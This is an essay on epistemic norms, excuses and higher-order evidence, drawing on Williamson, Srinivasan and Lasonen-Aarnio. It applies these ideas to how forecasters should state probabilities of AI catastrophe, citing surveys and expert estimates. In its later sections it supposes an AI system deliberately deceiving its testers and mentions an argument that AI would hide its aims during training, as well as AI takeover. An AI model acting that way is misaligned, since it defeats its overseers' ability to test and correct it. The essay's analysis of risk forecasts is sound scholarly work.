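Someone who misjudges an unmarked clock by one step may have credences that her evidence does not support, although she did her best to conditionalize. She could not have noticed the mistake, so it seems unfair to call her credences unjustified. Internalists often conclude from this that justification must depend only on things the believer can always tell.

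Srinivasan (2015), in *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, traces the complaint to the idea that anyone who breaks a norm deserves blame. W. D. Ross wrote in 1939 that the notion of obligation carries this idea with it, and Matthias Steup wrote in 1999 that a justified belief is one for which nobody can justly blame the believer. Srinivasan sets aside obvious exceptions, such as people who cannot comply or have never learned the norm, and considers the claim that a competent person who knows a norm and breaks it is always to blame. This claim could be true of a norm only if such a person can always tell whether she is following it. If Williamson's argument against luminosity is right, no interesting norm meets this condition.

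Suppose Fred knows that he ought to give his money to whichever of two charities is more effective. He researches them thoroughly, but his total evidence points to the less effective one, so he gives to that. Fred has broken the norm through bad luck and does not deserve blame. We could change the norm to require giving to the charity that is *probably* more effective on his evidence, and then Fred has complied. But if the evidence is almost evenly balanced, someone may be unable to tell which charity it favours and could break the new norm just as blamelessly.

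Srinivasan allows that norms can still be useful guides. A host who ought to set one more place at Passover than there will be guests can usually do so, even though a guest may fail to turn up. An internalist could still claim that people can follow internalist norms more often than externalist ones. That may be true, but it needs evidence, and Srinivasan points out that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel uses psychological research to argue that people often know their surroundings better than their own minds. Every theory therefore has to allow for people who blamelessly break its norms, which leaves open whether their beliefs are unjustified.

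### Hamlet's excuse

Williamson answers the complaint by separating justification from excuse. On his view, people should believe only what they know, and a belief is fully justified only if it follows this rule. People who break the rule without being able to tell have an excuse, so they are blameless, but their beliefs are still not justified. Cohen and Comesaña discuss his comparison with a careful surgeon who kills a patient because a lab technician with a grievance switched the labels on two bottles. The surgeon has a perfect excuse, but that does not justify killing the patient.

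Excuses also matter for a problem that improbable knowing causes. Williamson imagines that it is rational for Hamlet to do something if and only if he knows a certain claim, and that Hamlet is clear about this. Hamlet does know the claim, but it is almost certain on his evidence that he doesn't. For example, he might be looking at the clock with one-second steps, and the claim might be that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. The probability on his evidence that he knows this is 1/601, so the probability that acting is rational is also 1/601.

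As the case is described, Hamlet knows the claim, so Williamson concludes that it is rational for him to act. If he holds back, he has a good excuse but no justification. Williamson argues that only scepticism would rule out such cases, so he rejects the objection that Hamlet does not know the claim. The same problem arises if what Hamlet should do depends on what it is rational for him to *believe*, because a belief can be rational even when it is improbable on his evidence that it is rational.

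One could try to give Hamlet better advice by adding a norm for doubtful cases, such as "act only if it is probable on your evidence that you know the claim". Hamlet could follow this norm, because he knows the probability is tiny wherever the hand is. But following it would keep him from doing what is in fact rational. People also cannot always follow norms about probabilities. Suppose someone looking at the clock whose hand moves in one-minute steps should act if and only if it is more likely than not, on her evidence, that the hand is past 4:00. When the hand is at 4:00, five of the eleven positions she leaves open are past 4:00, so she should not act. When it is at 4:01, six of the eleven are, so she should. But at 4:01 she cannot rule out that the hand is at 4:00, so she cannot tell that she should act.

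In *Epistemological Ambivalence*, Williamson considers the norm to water the plants if and only if they need it. Since people cannot always tell what plants need, this norm gives rise to a second one, to water them if one has good evidence that they need it, where a probability of 80% might be good enough. Williamson argues that the second norm should not replace the first. People cannot always tell what their evidence is either, so if being unable to tell whether a norm's condition is met were a reason to replace the norm, we would have to replace the second norm with one about having good evidence that one has good evidence, and so on forever.

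Williamson keeps the original norm because the purpose of all these norms is for the plants to flourish. The norm about evidence still matters when we judge the gardener. If he has good evidence that the plants need water and is too lazy to water them, he has done something wrong, even if the evidence is misleading and the plants are fine.

### Complying and being disposed to comply

An excuse has to involve more than failing to notice a mistake. Cohen and Comesaña imagine a surgeon who grabs the nearest bottle and carelessly assumes that it contains the right medication. He thinks he is doing the right thing, just as the surgeon with the switched labels does, but he has no excuse. Williamson can explain the difference by distinguishing three layers of norms:

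- The primary norm is the original rule, such as the rule to believe only what one knows.
- The secondary norm is to be disposed to comply with the primary norm.
- The tertiary norm is to do what someone with that disposition would do.

As Dykstra explains in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Williamson argues that a belief is justified if it meets the primary norm and excused if it meets only the tertiary norm. The surgeon with the switched labels did what a surgeon with good dispositions would have done, whereas the careless surgeon did not. A surgeon who rarely reads labels but happens to read them today meets the tertiary norm but not the secondary one.

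Someone can follow the tertiary norm, which is to do what a well-disposed person would do, without following her evidence. In unusual conditions, a gardener who is disposed to water plants when they need it may misjudge his evidence and leave them dry when his evidence supports watering them. People also cannot always tell whether they are following the tertiary norm. Williamson does not need them to be able to, since someone can have an excuse without being able to tell that she has one.

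### Unreasonable knowledge

A person can also comply with the norm for belief while showing a bad disposition. *Unreasonable Knowledge* (Lasonen-Aarnio 2010) describes Suzy, who sees that an object is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that the lighting would make an object of any colour look red. Suzy ignores this and still believes that the object is red. Most philosophers think she no longer knows it.

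Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Suzy may still know the colour. If Suzy keeps the belief she formed by looking, it is hard to see why the false report would make that belief unsafe. She could not easily have been wrong about the colour when she first looked, and we can suppose that even after the report she could not easily have switched to believing it was some other colour.

On this account, Suzy is at fault because she is unreasonable. Reasonable people manage their beliefs in ways that tend to produce knowledge and avoid false beliefs across a wide range of normal situations. One method is to believe what one sees even when there is evidence that one's senses are unreliable. Anyone who follows it successfully gets a true belief, because nobody can see that an object is red unless it is red. But a person who adopts this method will also tend to believe what she only seems to see when she has such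 evidence. Warnings about strange lighting are often true, so this tendency will give her false beliefs on other occasions.

Lasonen-Aarnio compares Suzy to a mountaineer who climbs a very difficult route only because she carries no spare gas and is prepared to turn back very late. She reaches the top, but she deserves criticism if she wants to climb many mountains. Level-splitters can apply the same account to Anton, the anaesthetist who stays confident of the right dose after the chef confesses to drugging him. He may know that the dose is right, but his disposition to ignore such warnings would endanger his patients on other days.

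To explain why people deny that Suzy knows, Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that in ordinary cases people know things *because* they are reasonable, so we use reasonableness as a test for knowledge. She also considers an explanation based on improbable knowing, on which the warning makes it improbable on Suzy's evidence that she knows the colour, and we mistake this for her not knowing it. But this second explanation does not seem to cover every case. Suppose a man puts a red ball and a black ball in a bag, then draws a ball and replaces it 10,000 times, and gets the red one every time. If he still believes that there is a black ball in the bag, most people would again deny that he knows it, even though he formed the belief by looking and the draws cast no doubt on that.

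### The deceived twin

If only knowledge is fully justified, the brain in a vat that seems to see two bananas is not fully justified in believing that they are there, while its twin, who sees real bananas, is fully justified. Stewart Cohen wrote in 1984 that it seemed "clearly false" to deny that the brain's beliefs could be justified, in a passage quoted in Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* (2020). He argued that if we have every reason to think that perception is reliable, the mere fact that it isn't should not affect our justification. Philosophers call this the new evil demon problem for externalism, after the demon that Descartes imagined deceiving him.

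Williamson replies that the brain in a vat is blameless because it has an excuse. He adds that it may have the same good dispositions as its twin, but in circumstances where they don't work. He compares it to a communication system during a lightning strike. The system may be undamaged, but it isn't working well while the lightning interferes with the signal, even if the noise happens to match the original message. Lasonen-Aarnio also counts brains in vats as reasonable.

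Cohen and Comesaña object that this excuse depends on the kind of justification that Williamson plays down. They think the surgeon with the switched labels is excusable because it was *rational* for him to believe he was doing the right thing. They call such beliefs rationally justified and see no reason to treat this as a lesser kind of justification. Suppose two people shoot at a terrorist who is about to blow up a school, and only one hits him. The one who hits him has done better, but she was no better justified in shooting. Similarly, they argue, someone who gains knowledge is no better justified in believing a claim than someone who rationally believes it but blamelessly fails to know it.

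They also point out that rational justification is more than an excuse. A surgeon who carelessly picked the wrong bottle because of a minor stroke would have an excuse, but it would not have been rational for him to think he was doing the right thing. A view on which the stroke victim and the brain in a vat are both merely excusable would miss an important difference between them. Williamson can describe this difference, because the brain meets the tertiary norm and the stroke victim presumably does not. Clayton Littlejohn argues that being rational is a crucial part of some standard excuses. An externalist can therefore agree that rationality explains the excuse without accepting that it amounts to justification.

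This leaves the question of why meeting the tertiary norm should not count as justification. Williamson relies on cases in which a belief meets that norm but still seems unjustified. Dykstra replies that once we state the norm more carefully, the beliefs in these cases do not meet it, so Williamson needs another argument. But Cohen and Comesaña's alternative does not answer the original complaint either. They hold that rationality requires people to conform their beliefs to their evidence, and people who cannot always tell what their evidence is may fail to do so without noticing.

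Srinivasan challenges the idea that intuitions about particular cases favour internalism. In one of her examples, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's home. The friend's father is polite and welcoming, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She is right, and her belief comes from a reliable sensitivity to subtle cues that she registers without being aware of them. She does not know that she has this sensitivity. Srinivasan thinks that Nour's belief is intuitively justified. Yet Nour resembles Norman, whom Laurence BonJour invented as a counterexample to externalism. Norman is reliably clairvoyant without knowing it, and his clairvoyance makes him believe that the president is in New York. BonJour considers this belief no better than a hunch.

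Another example parallels the brain in a vat. Radha's husband regularly beats her, and everyone she trusts tells her it must be her fault. After thorough reflection, she believes she deserves it. She has done the best she can with misleading evidence, so she is blameless, but Srinivasan thinks her belief is clearly not justified. Srinivasan's explanation is that when false beliefs help to sustain oppression, we care more about whether someone is in touch with reality than about how conscientious she has been.

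An internalist can answer that our moral reaction to Radha's situation distorts our judgement of her belief. Srinivasan herself suspects that internalists would be more inclined to call a woman's false belief justified if she believed, on similar evidence, that she deserved the last slice of cake. So the examples don't prove externalism. But Radha's case shows that it can be natural to call a belief unjustified without blaming the believer, which is what Williamson needs to answer the charge of unfairness.

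### When every option breaks a norm

Williamson suggests that some of these cases are puzzling because they are dilemmas, in which a person breaks some norm whatever she does. A mathematician has proved a surprising theorem, but several distinguished colleagues tell her the proof contains a subtle fallacy. They are wrong, and she cannot quite follow their explanations. If she goes on believing that her proof is valid, she may know that it is, but only because she has a bad tendency to ignore expert criticism. If she gives up the belief, she shows a better disposition but loses knowledge. A brain in a vat that starts to wonder whether it is one may face the reverse problem. By suspending judgement it avoids a false belief, but only because it has a bad tendency to let sceptical doubts paralyse it.

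Norms about evidence produce dilemmas too. Suppose a gardener should water plants that need it and should also act on good evidence about what they need. If the plants need water but he has good evidence that they don't, he breaks one of these norms whatever he does. The same can happen with belief. To avoid this, we might say that people should accept a claim if their evidence for it is good, should not accept it if their evidence is bad, and may do either in between. This removes some conflicts, but a person with good evidence for a claim may still have good evidence that her evidence for it is bad.

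Williamson admits that such conflicts are not typical dilemmas, because the gardener is not fully aware of his situation, and the person who feels torn is usually an onlooker. He warns that dilemmas can mislead us into rejecting correct norms, because someone who complies with a correct norm may break another that derives from it, and so seem to act wrongly. This would explain why it seems irrational for Hamlet to act on what he knows. It gives Hamlet no advice, but Williamson sees no reason to expect a theory of knowledge to keep rational people out of bad predicaments. Internalists who want norms that tell people what to do will find this unsatisfying, but if Srinivasan is right, their own norms sometimes fail to do that too.

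## How a forecaster can be unsure of the probability of AI catastrophe on her own evidence

A forecaster will find it hard to match her confidence to her evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't really know how worried he ought to be, which is a doubt about what his evidence supports. He was aware that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about AI than about climate change.

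Suppose a forecaster asks how probable an AI catastrophe is, given everything she has learned. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If her credence in such a catastrophe is 10%, she can rationally be unsure whether her evidence supports that figure, because she may be unable to tell what she has learned or how strongly it bears on the question.

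### Where the doubt comes from

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A forecaster who reads their posts learns that two industry insiders are alarmed, but she can less easily tell whether she has learned anything about AI itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. But Hubinger may have seen test results that outsiders haven't. If an insider knows a fact about an unreleased system and passes it on, the forecaster can come to know it too, whereas if he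 has misread the results, she learns only that he said it. She may have no way to tell which of these has happened.

She can also mistake what a careful report says. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) announced a long-running panel of AI experts, and in November 2025 its readers found an error in the panel's first report. The report said that experts assigned a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress. The organisers had actually asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that this scenario best matched reality. They corrected the wording, but anyone who had relied on the original version had treated a false claim as part of her evidence.

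The forecaster can also have every word of a technical argument in front of her and be unable to tell how much it supports its conclusion, like the sleepless student who doubts her answer to a maths problem. Suppose she reads an argument that a capable AI system would hide its aims during training. She may follow every step without noticing that one of them holds only for systems that plan far ahead.

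Some of her confidence probably comes from things she has forgotten. She may have read a paper two years ago that persuaded her some danger was remote, and now remember none of its reasoning. Under E=K, the paper's conclusion is part of her evidence if she still knows it, but not if all she has left is a feeling of confidence.

Knowledge about AI also goes out of date. A forecaster may have known that no AI system could do a certain kind of research unaided, but once that became false she no longer knew it, even if nothing in her mind had changed. This has probably happened to many forecasters, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that nearly everyone expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

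Even with a complete list of her evidence, a forecaster could still be unsure what probability it supports, because she would have to weigh it. Humanity has survived every earlier technology, which favours a low probability, but earlier technologies may be a poor guide to machines that can outthink people. There is no agreed formula for combining these considerations.

### A report from an insider

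A small model shows how doubt about a single report affects her evidential probability. All the numbers in it are invented. An insider at an AI company tells the forecaster that a new system deliberately deceived the people testing it. In the good case, the insider is reliable and she comes to know this fact. In the bad case, the insider is wrong and she can't tell. Given that the insider has made the report, the good case has a prior probability of 0.75. The probability of catastrophe is 0.20 in the good case and 0.04 in the bad case, which gives four possibilities:

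| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good case | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Bad case | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

In the good case, her evidence includes the fact that the system deceived its testers. This rules out the bad case, so her evidence supports a credence of 0.15/0.75 = 0.20 in catastrophe. In the bad case, she has only the fact that the insider said so, which leaves both cases open, so her evidence supports a credence of 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16. This example has the same structure as the red wall example.

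In the bad case, she should be 0.75 confident that her evidence supports a credence of 0.20 in catastrophe, and 0.25 confident that it supports 0.16. The expected value of the supported credence is therefore (0.75 × 0.20) + (0.25 × 0.16) = 0.19. If she follows her evidence, her own credence will be 0.16, which is lower than that expected value.

Reflection fails here too. If she learned that her evidence supported exactly 0.16, she could infer that the insider was wrong, and her credence in catastrophe should fall to 0.01/0.25 = 0.04.

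An internalist will reject this description and say that the forecaster's evidence in both cases is only that the insider made the report, so it supports a probability of 0.16 in both. Salow's elusive externalism gives the same answer once the forecaster takes seriously the possibility that the insider is wrong.

On either view, she may still be unsure how far to trust the insider. If the report makes the good case only 0.5 probable, her evidence supports a credence in catastrophe of (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.12. She can know exactly what the insider said and still be unsure whether it supports 0.12 or 0.16.

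### How much doubt is compatible with 10%

The insider model satisfies Dorst's rule Trust, so his limits on higher-order doubt apply to the forecaster. If her evidence supports a credence of 10% in catastrophe, she can assign a probability of at most 0.10/0.20 = 1/2 to "my evidence supports 20% or more", and at most 0.10/0.50 = 1/5 to "my evidence supports 50% or more".

She could reach these limits only if she were certain that there would be no catastrophe whenever her evidence supported less than the figure in question, which is hardly realistic. Suppose instead she thinks that catastrophe would be 5% likely if her evidence supported a probability below 20%. If *x* is the probability that her evidence supports 20% or more, then 0.20*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) can't exceed 0.10, so *x* is at most 1/3. The same calculation for 50% gives at most 1/9.

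Trust allows much more doubt in the other direction. A forecaster with 10% credence in catastrophe has 90% credence that there won't be one, so she can give up to 0.90/0.99, or about 91%, to "my evidence supports 1% or less". To reach 91%, she would have to be certain of catastrophe if her evidence supported more than 1%. But she can consistently think that the sceptics have probably read the evidence correctly, provided she thinks the danger is severe if they haven't.

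These limits hold only where Trust does. If two insiders reported to her on unrelated matters, she would be in the same position as the woman with two paintings, each of which may be fake. On the externalist description, Trust fails in that case, so the limits can't cover every claim such a forecaster considers.

### How far informed forecasters disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and 89 experts. From June to October they made forecasts alone, then in teams, and exchanged arguments. The institute rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, but few people changed their minds much.

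*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group were all domain experts, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The two groups looked together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views most. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point, out of roughly 20.

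The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

| Year of study | Event | Less worried group | More worried group | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2.1% (superforecasters) | 12% (experts) | 6 |
| 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (experts) | 8 |
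| 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% (sceptics) | 20% (concerned) | 208 |

The last row exaggerates how far informed people typically disagree, because the institute chose the participants for their disagreement. The gap also depends on the question. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

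Surveys reach more researchers but give them less chance to share arguments. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Half gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. If a researcher's answer changes with the wording, it is a poor guide to what her evidence supports.

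Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again surveyed the expert panel whose first report needed correcting, asking about an AI catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
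|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also gives forecasts obtained from four leading AI models on 10 September 2026. The models' probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The experts' 5% for 2100 is lower than the 12% from the 2022 tournament, but the two groups contain different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

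Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about smaller harms. Experts gave a median probability of 62%, and superforecasters 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. In their written reasons, they mainly disagreed about whether such events would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

### What the disagreement shows

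*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. These figures don't directly measure higher-order uncertainty. An expert who gives a wide range for, say, the future cost of cybercrime is unsure about that cost, but she might be certain that her evidence supports exactly that range.

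The disagreement bears on her uncertainty less directly, as it did for the juror and Pete. If the sceptics and the concerned group had the same evidence, and that evidence supported only one credence, they could not both be right to hold 0.12% and 20% respectively. A forecaster who thought the groups equally able, and had no other way to tell which was mistaken, should then be unsure what their shared evidence supports.

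But the groups probably didn't have the same evidence. Over months of discussion they could exchange arguments, but not everything that shaped their judgement. An AI researcher may have spent years watching systems learn things that nobody expected, while a superforecaster watched dramatic predictions fail. Each can summarize this experience for the other, but the summary is weaker evidence than the experience itself.

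The concerned and sceptical groups may also have started from different priors. When a person conditionalizes, her evidence multiplies her prior odds by a number that measures how strongly it favours catastrophe. The groups' final odds differ by a factor of 208, which could come entirely from their priors or entirely from their evidence, but probably comes from both. The Forecasting Research Institute found more support for differences in worldview and long-term expectations than for the idea that the groups had misunderstood each other.

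Some philosophers think that several priors can be equally reasonable, in which case both groups might be rational. Dorst assumes that a body of evidence always supports a single opinion, but calls this a modelling choice. He adds that if a person's prior also helps determine which opinion is rational for her, she can be unsure what her prior and her evidence together support. This seems right for most forecasters, who have never written down a prior and could not say whether their odds of catastrophe were one in ten or one in a thousand before they read anything about AI.

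Track records can reduce some of this uncertainty. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, which is a reason to trust the experts more about its speed. The panel's probability of catastrophe by 2100 rises from 2% in the slow scenario to 10% in the rapid one. But people who are good at predicting AI's capabilities may be no better than others at predicting whether governments would heed a warning, and no comparable track record exists for catastrophes on this scale.

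## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe should report

When a forecaster puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and is unsure what her evidence supports, her figure could mean several things:

- Her credence.
- The evidential probability, whatever her credence.
- Her expectation of the evidential probability.
- The range of figures that, for all she can tell, her evidence supports.
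- A single figure with a note on how easily new evidence would move it.

In the insider model, someone at an AI company tells her that a system deceived its testers, and she can't tell whether he is wrong. Suppose her credence matches her evidence.

| What she reports | Good case (the insider is right) | Bad case (the insider is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Evidential probability | 0.20 | 0.16 |
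| Expected evidential probability | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Range her evidence might support | only 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| Figure with a note | 0.20, and confirming the report would not change it | 0.16, rising to 0.20 if the report is right and falling to 0.04 if it is wrong |

In the bad case, she might instead be as alarmed as in the good case. She would then be sincere in reporting a credence of 20%, but mistaken if she said her evidence supported 20%.

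### Why 0.16 is a better report than 0.19

In the bad case, 0.16 is a better answer than 0.19 for listeners who want to know about catastrophe, as most do. On her evidence, the expected Brier error of reporting 0.16 is (0.16 × 0.84²) + (0.84 × 0.16²) = 0.1344, compared with (0.16 × 0.81²) + (0.84 × 0.19²) = 0.1353 for 0.19. Reporting 0.19 may look more careful because it allows for her doubt about what her evidence supports, but it would minimise her expected squared error only if someone asked her to estimate the evidential probability itself.

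The lower figure, 0.16, already reflects her doubt about the insider. The probability of catastrophe is 0.20 if he is right and 0.04 if he is wrong, so the overall probability is (0.75 × 0.20) + (0.25 × 0.04) = 0.16. The calculation that gives 0.19 replaces 0.04 with 0.16, because 0.16 is the probability her evidence supports in the bad case, where she doesn't know that he is wrong.

If she must give the same figure in both cases, her expected error, averaged over the two, is 0.1344 if she says 0.16 and 0.1360 if she says 0.20. On the externalist description, 0.16 is too low in the good case. She would do slightly better, with an expected error of 0.1332, by saying 0.20 in the good case and 0.16 in the bad case. But if she tried this and failed to notice when she was in the bad case, she would always say 0.20 and do worse than if she always said 0.16.

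### What a range means

The forecaster's range of 0.16 to 0.20 is not a confidence interval, though it is easy to mistake for one. A 95% confidence interval for a bent coin's chance of landing heads, calculated from many tosses, comes from a method that captures the true chance in 95% of repeated experiments. Nobody can repeat this century to see how often AI causes a catastrophe. The forecaster's range also doesn't describe a physical chance. Suppose there is such a chance, and it is 0.20 if the insider is right and 0.04 if he is wrong. If he is wrong, the chance lies outside her range.

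The range is also not an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities that some philosophers think best represents a person's opinion when evidence is thin. Suppose a precaution costs 18 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if there were a catastrophe. It is worth taking at a probability of 0.20 but not at 0.16, so someone whose imprecise credence covered that whole range might have no settled view about whether to take it. The forecaster in the bad case has a credence of exactly 0.16 and is unsure only whether her evidence supports it. She should decline the precaution, because at 0.16 it prevents an expected loss of only 16. If she used 0.19, she would accept it and, by her actual credence, expect to be 2 units worse off.

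One figure is therefore enough for that choice, but not for deciding whether to investigate further. Suppose she can check the insider's report before she decides. If he is right, which has a probability of 0.75, she takes the precaution and gains 20 − 18 = 2 units. If he is wrong, she declines it and gains nothing. Checking is therefore worth 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 units. Another forecaster might have the same credence of 0.16 for reasons unrelated to the insider, and the check would be worth nothing to him. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence would not easily move it, and his is more resilient than hers to news about the insider.

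Some published ranges describe levels of risk rather than what the evidence supports. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that "means are misleading" and prefers to say the risk is more likely than not below 3%. That describes the spread well, but a decision still depends on the mean. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk is 1% and 10% confident that it is 40% should have a credence of 4.9% in catastrophe, even though the risk is probably 1%.

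### Reading published figures

Most published figures are best read as credences, though many of them are only rough limits. Shendruk quotes Evan Hubinger introducing his ">10%" with "I personally think", so he was reporting his own confidence, but he gave no upper limit. Shendruk's table of well-known estimates lists Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at ">0%". A listener learns almost nothing from this figure, because it is compatible with both one in a billion and 99%.

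Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that his chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe "might be somewhere between 10% and 25%". He may have given a range because he was unsure of his own credence, or because he was unsure which credence his evidence supported. His figure covers catastrophes short of extinction, and it includes harm that people and nations do with AI as well as failures of the AI itself, so it isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's.

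Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made three statements in autumn 2026 that are easy to misread if one ignores their conditions. In September he warned of "meaningful risk" that humanity would irreversibly lose control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). At a lecture in Toronto in November, he said that an AI takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview a week later, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

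His two figures differed because the coin flip covered three years of the fastest possible development, whereas the later figure covered one year and allowed for developers slowing down, not because he had become less worried within a week. The later figure reads best as a rough credence. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes it sound more exact than it was, since someone with a credence of 6% could also say that the risk was more like 10% than 1%.

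A range can also combine several people's opinions. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has six authors, so the range probably covers their different credences. The forecast covers only what AI will be able to do, and the probability of catastrophe also depends on how likely such AI would be to cause one. With a 50% chance of arriving, such AI adds 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe if it would cause one 20% of the time, but only one point if it would do so 2% of the time.

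The ranges in Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, are harder to interpret. Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and for a 90% interval around that probability. The interval could be for a physical chance, for the probabilities that the evidence might support, or for the answers that a model might give after more reasoning. More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their intervals, mostly towards higher risk, so the estimates alone would not have shown this effect.

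### What a listener needs besides the number

A listener first needs to know which event the speaker means, by when, and under what conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that some people who state a "P(doom)", or probability of doom, mean extinction, while others mean permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that two estimates can differ just because they are based on different assumptions about safeguards or the chances of recovery.

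She also needs to know which evidence the figure rests on, because forecasters often rely on the same evidence. The evaluation group METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. This estimate was the AI Futures Project's biggest source for its new forecast, and Constantin reports that Christiano cited it too. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström then wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview had encouraged him to expect transformative AI even sooner.

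Suppose a listener has a credence of 5% in catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19, and METR's estimate should double those odds. Her credence should then rise to 2/21, or about 10%. If she instead doubles the odds separately for each of three forecasters who rely on that estimate, she ends up with odds of 8 to 19, or a credence of about 30%. A forecaster can help her avoid this by saying whether other people's opinions influenced the figure, and what it would have been without that influence.

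The listener should also ask what would change the figure. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their models and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, they made their forecasts much earlier. By their calculation, METR's estimate implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, and even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. Readers in August would have benefited from knowing how far the forecasts would move if progress sped up that much, and they could learn little about this from the forecasters' confidence.

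### Whether governments should use these figures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They do not object to forecasters having such credences, but they think that a government which restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability:

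- Past cases. Insurers can use the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI.
- A theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of collisions, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and government.
- The forecaster's judgement. A good track record can be a reason to trust someone who cannot explain her figure, but a record of predicting elections, say, does not show skill at predicting extinction.

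In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives another reason to doubt estimates based on past cases. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply to current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can barely tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast, but one never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecast different events, and only one event in a hundred has a true probability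 below 1%. If both forecast the same events, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, about a thousand forecasts from each would be enough with the logarithmic score. But we would learn little from even that record about their skill at predicting extinction.

They suspect that selection bias makes estimates too high, and they would trust forecasting specialists over AI experts. Many people become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and anyone who thinks it that powerful can reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. People who already think a catastrophe likely may also be more inclined to take up forecasting. The superforecasters' poor showing in Todd's comparison has since weakened the case for preferring forecasting specialists, at least for forecasts of progress. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic in the same comparison.

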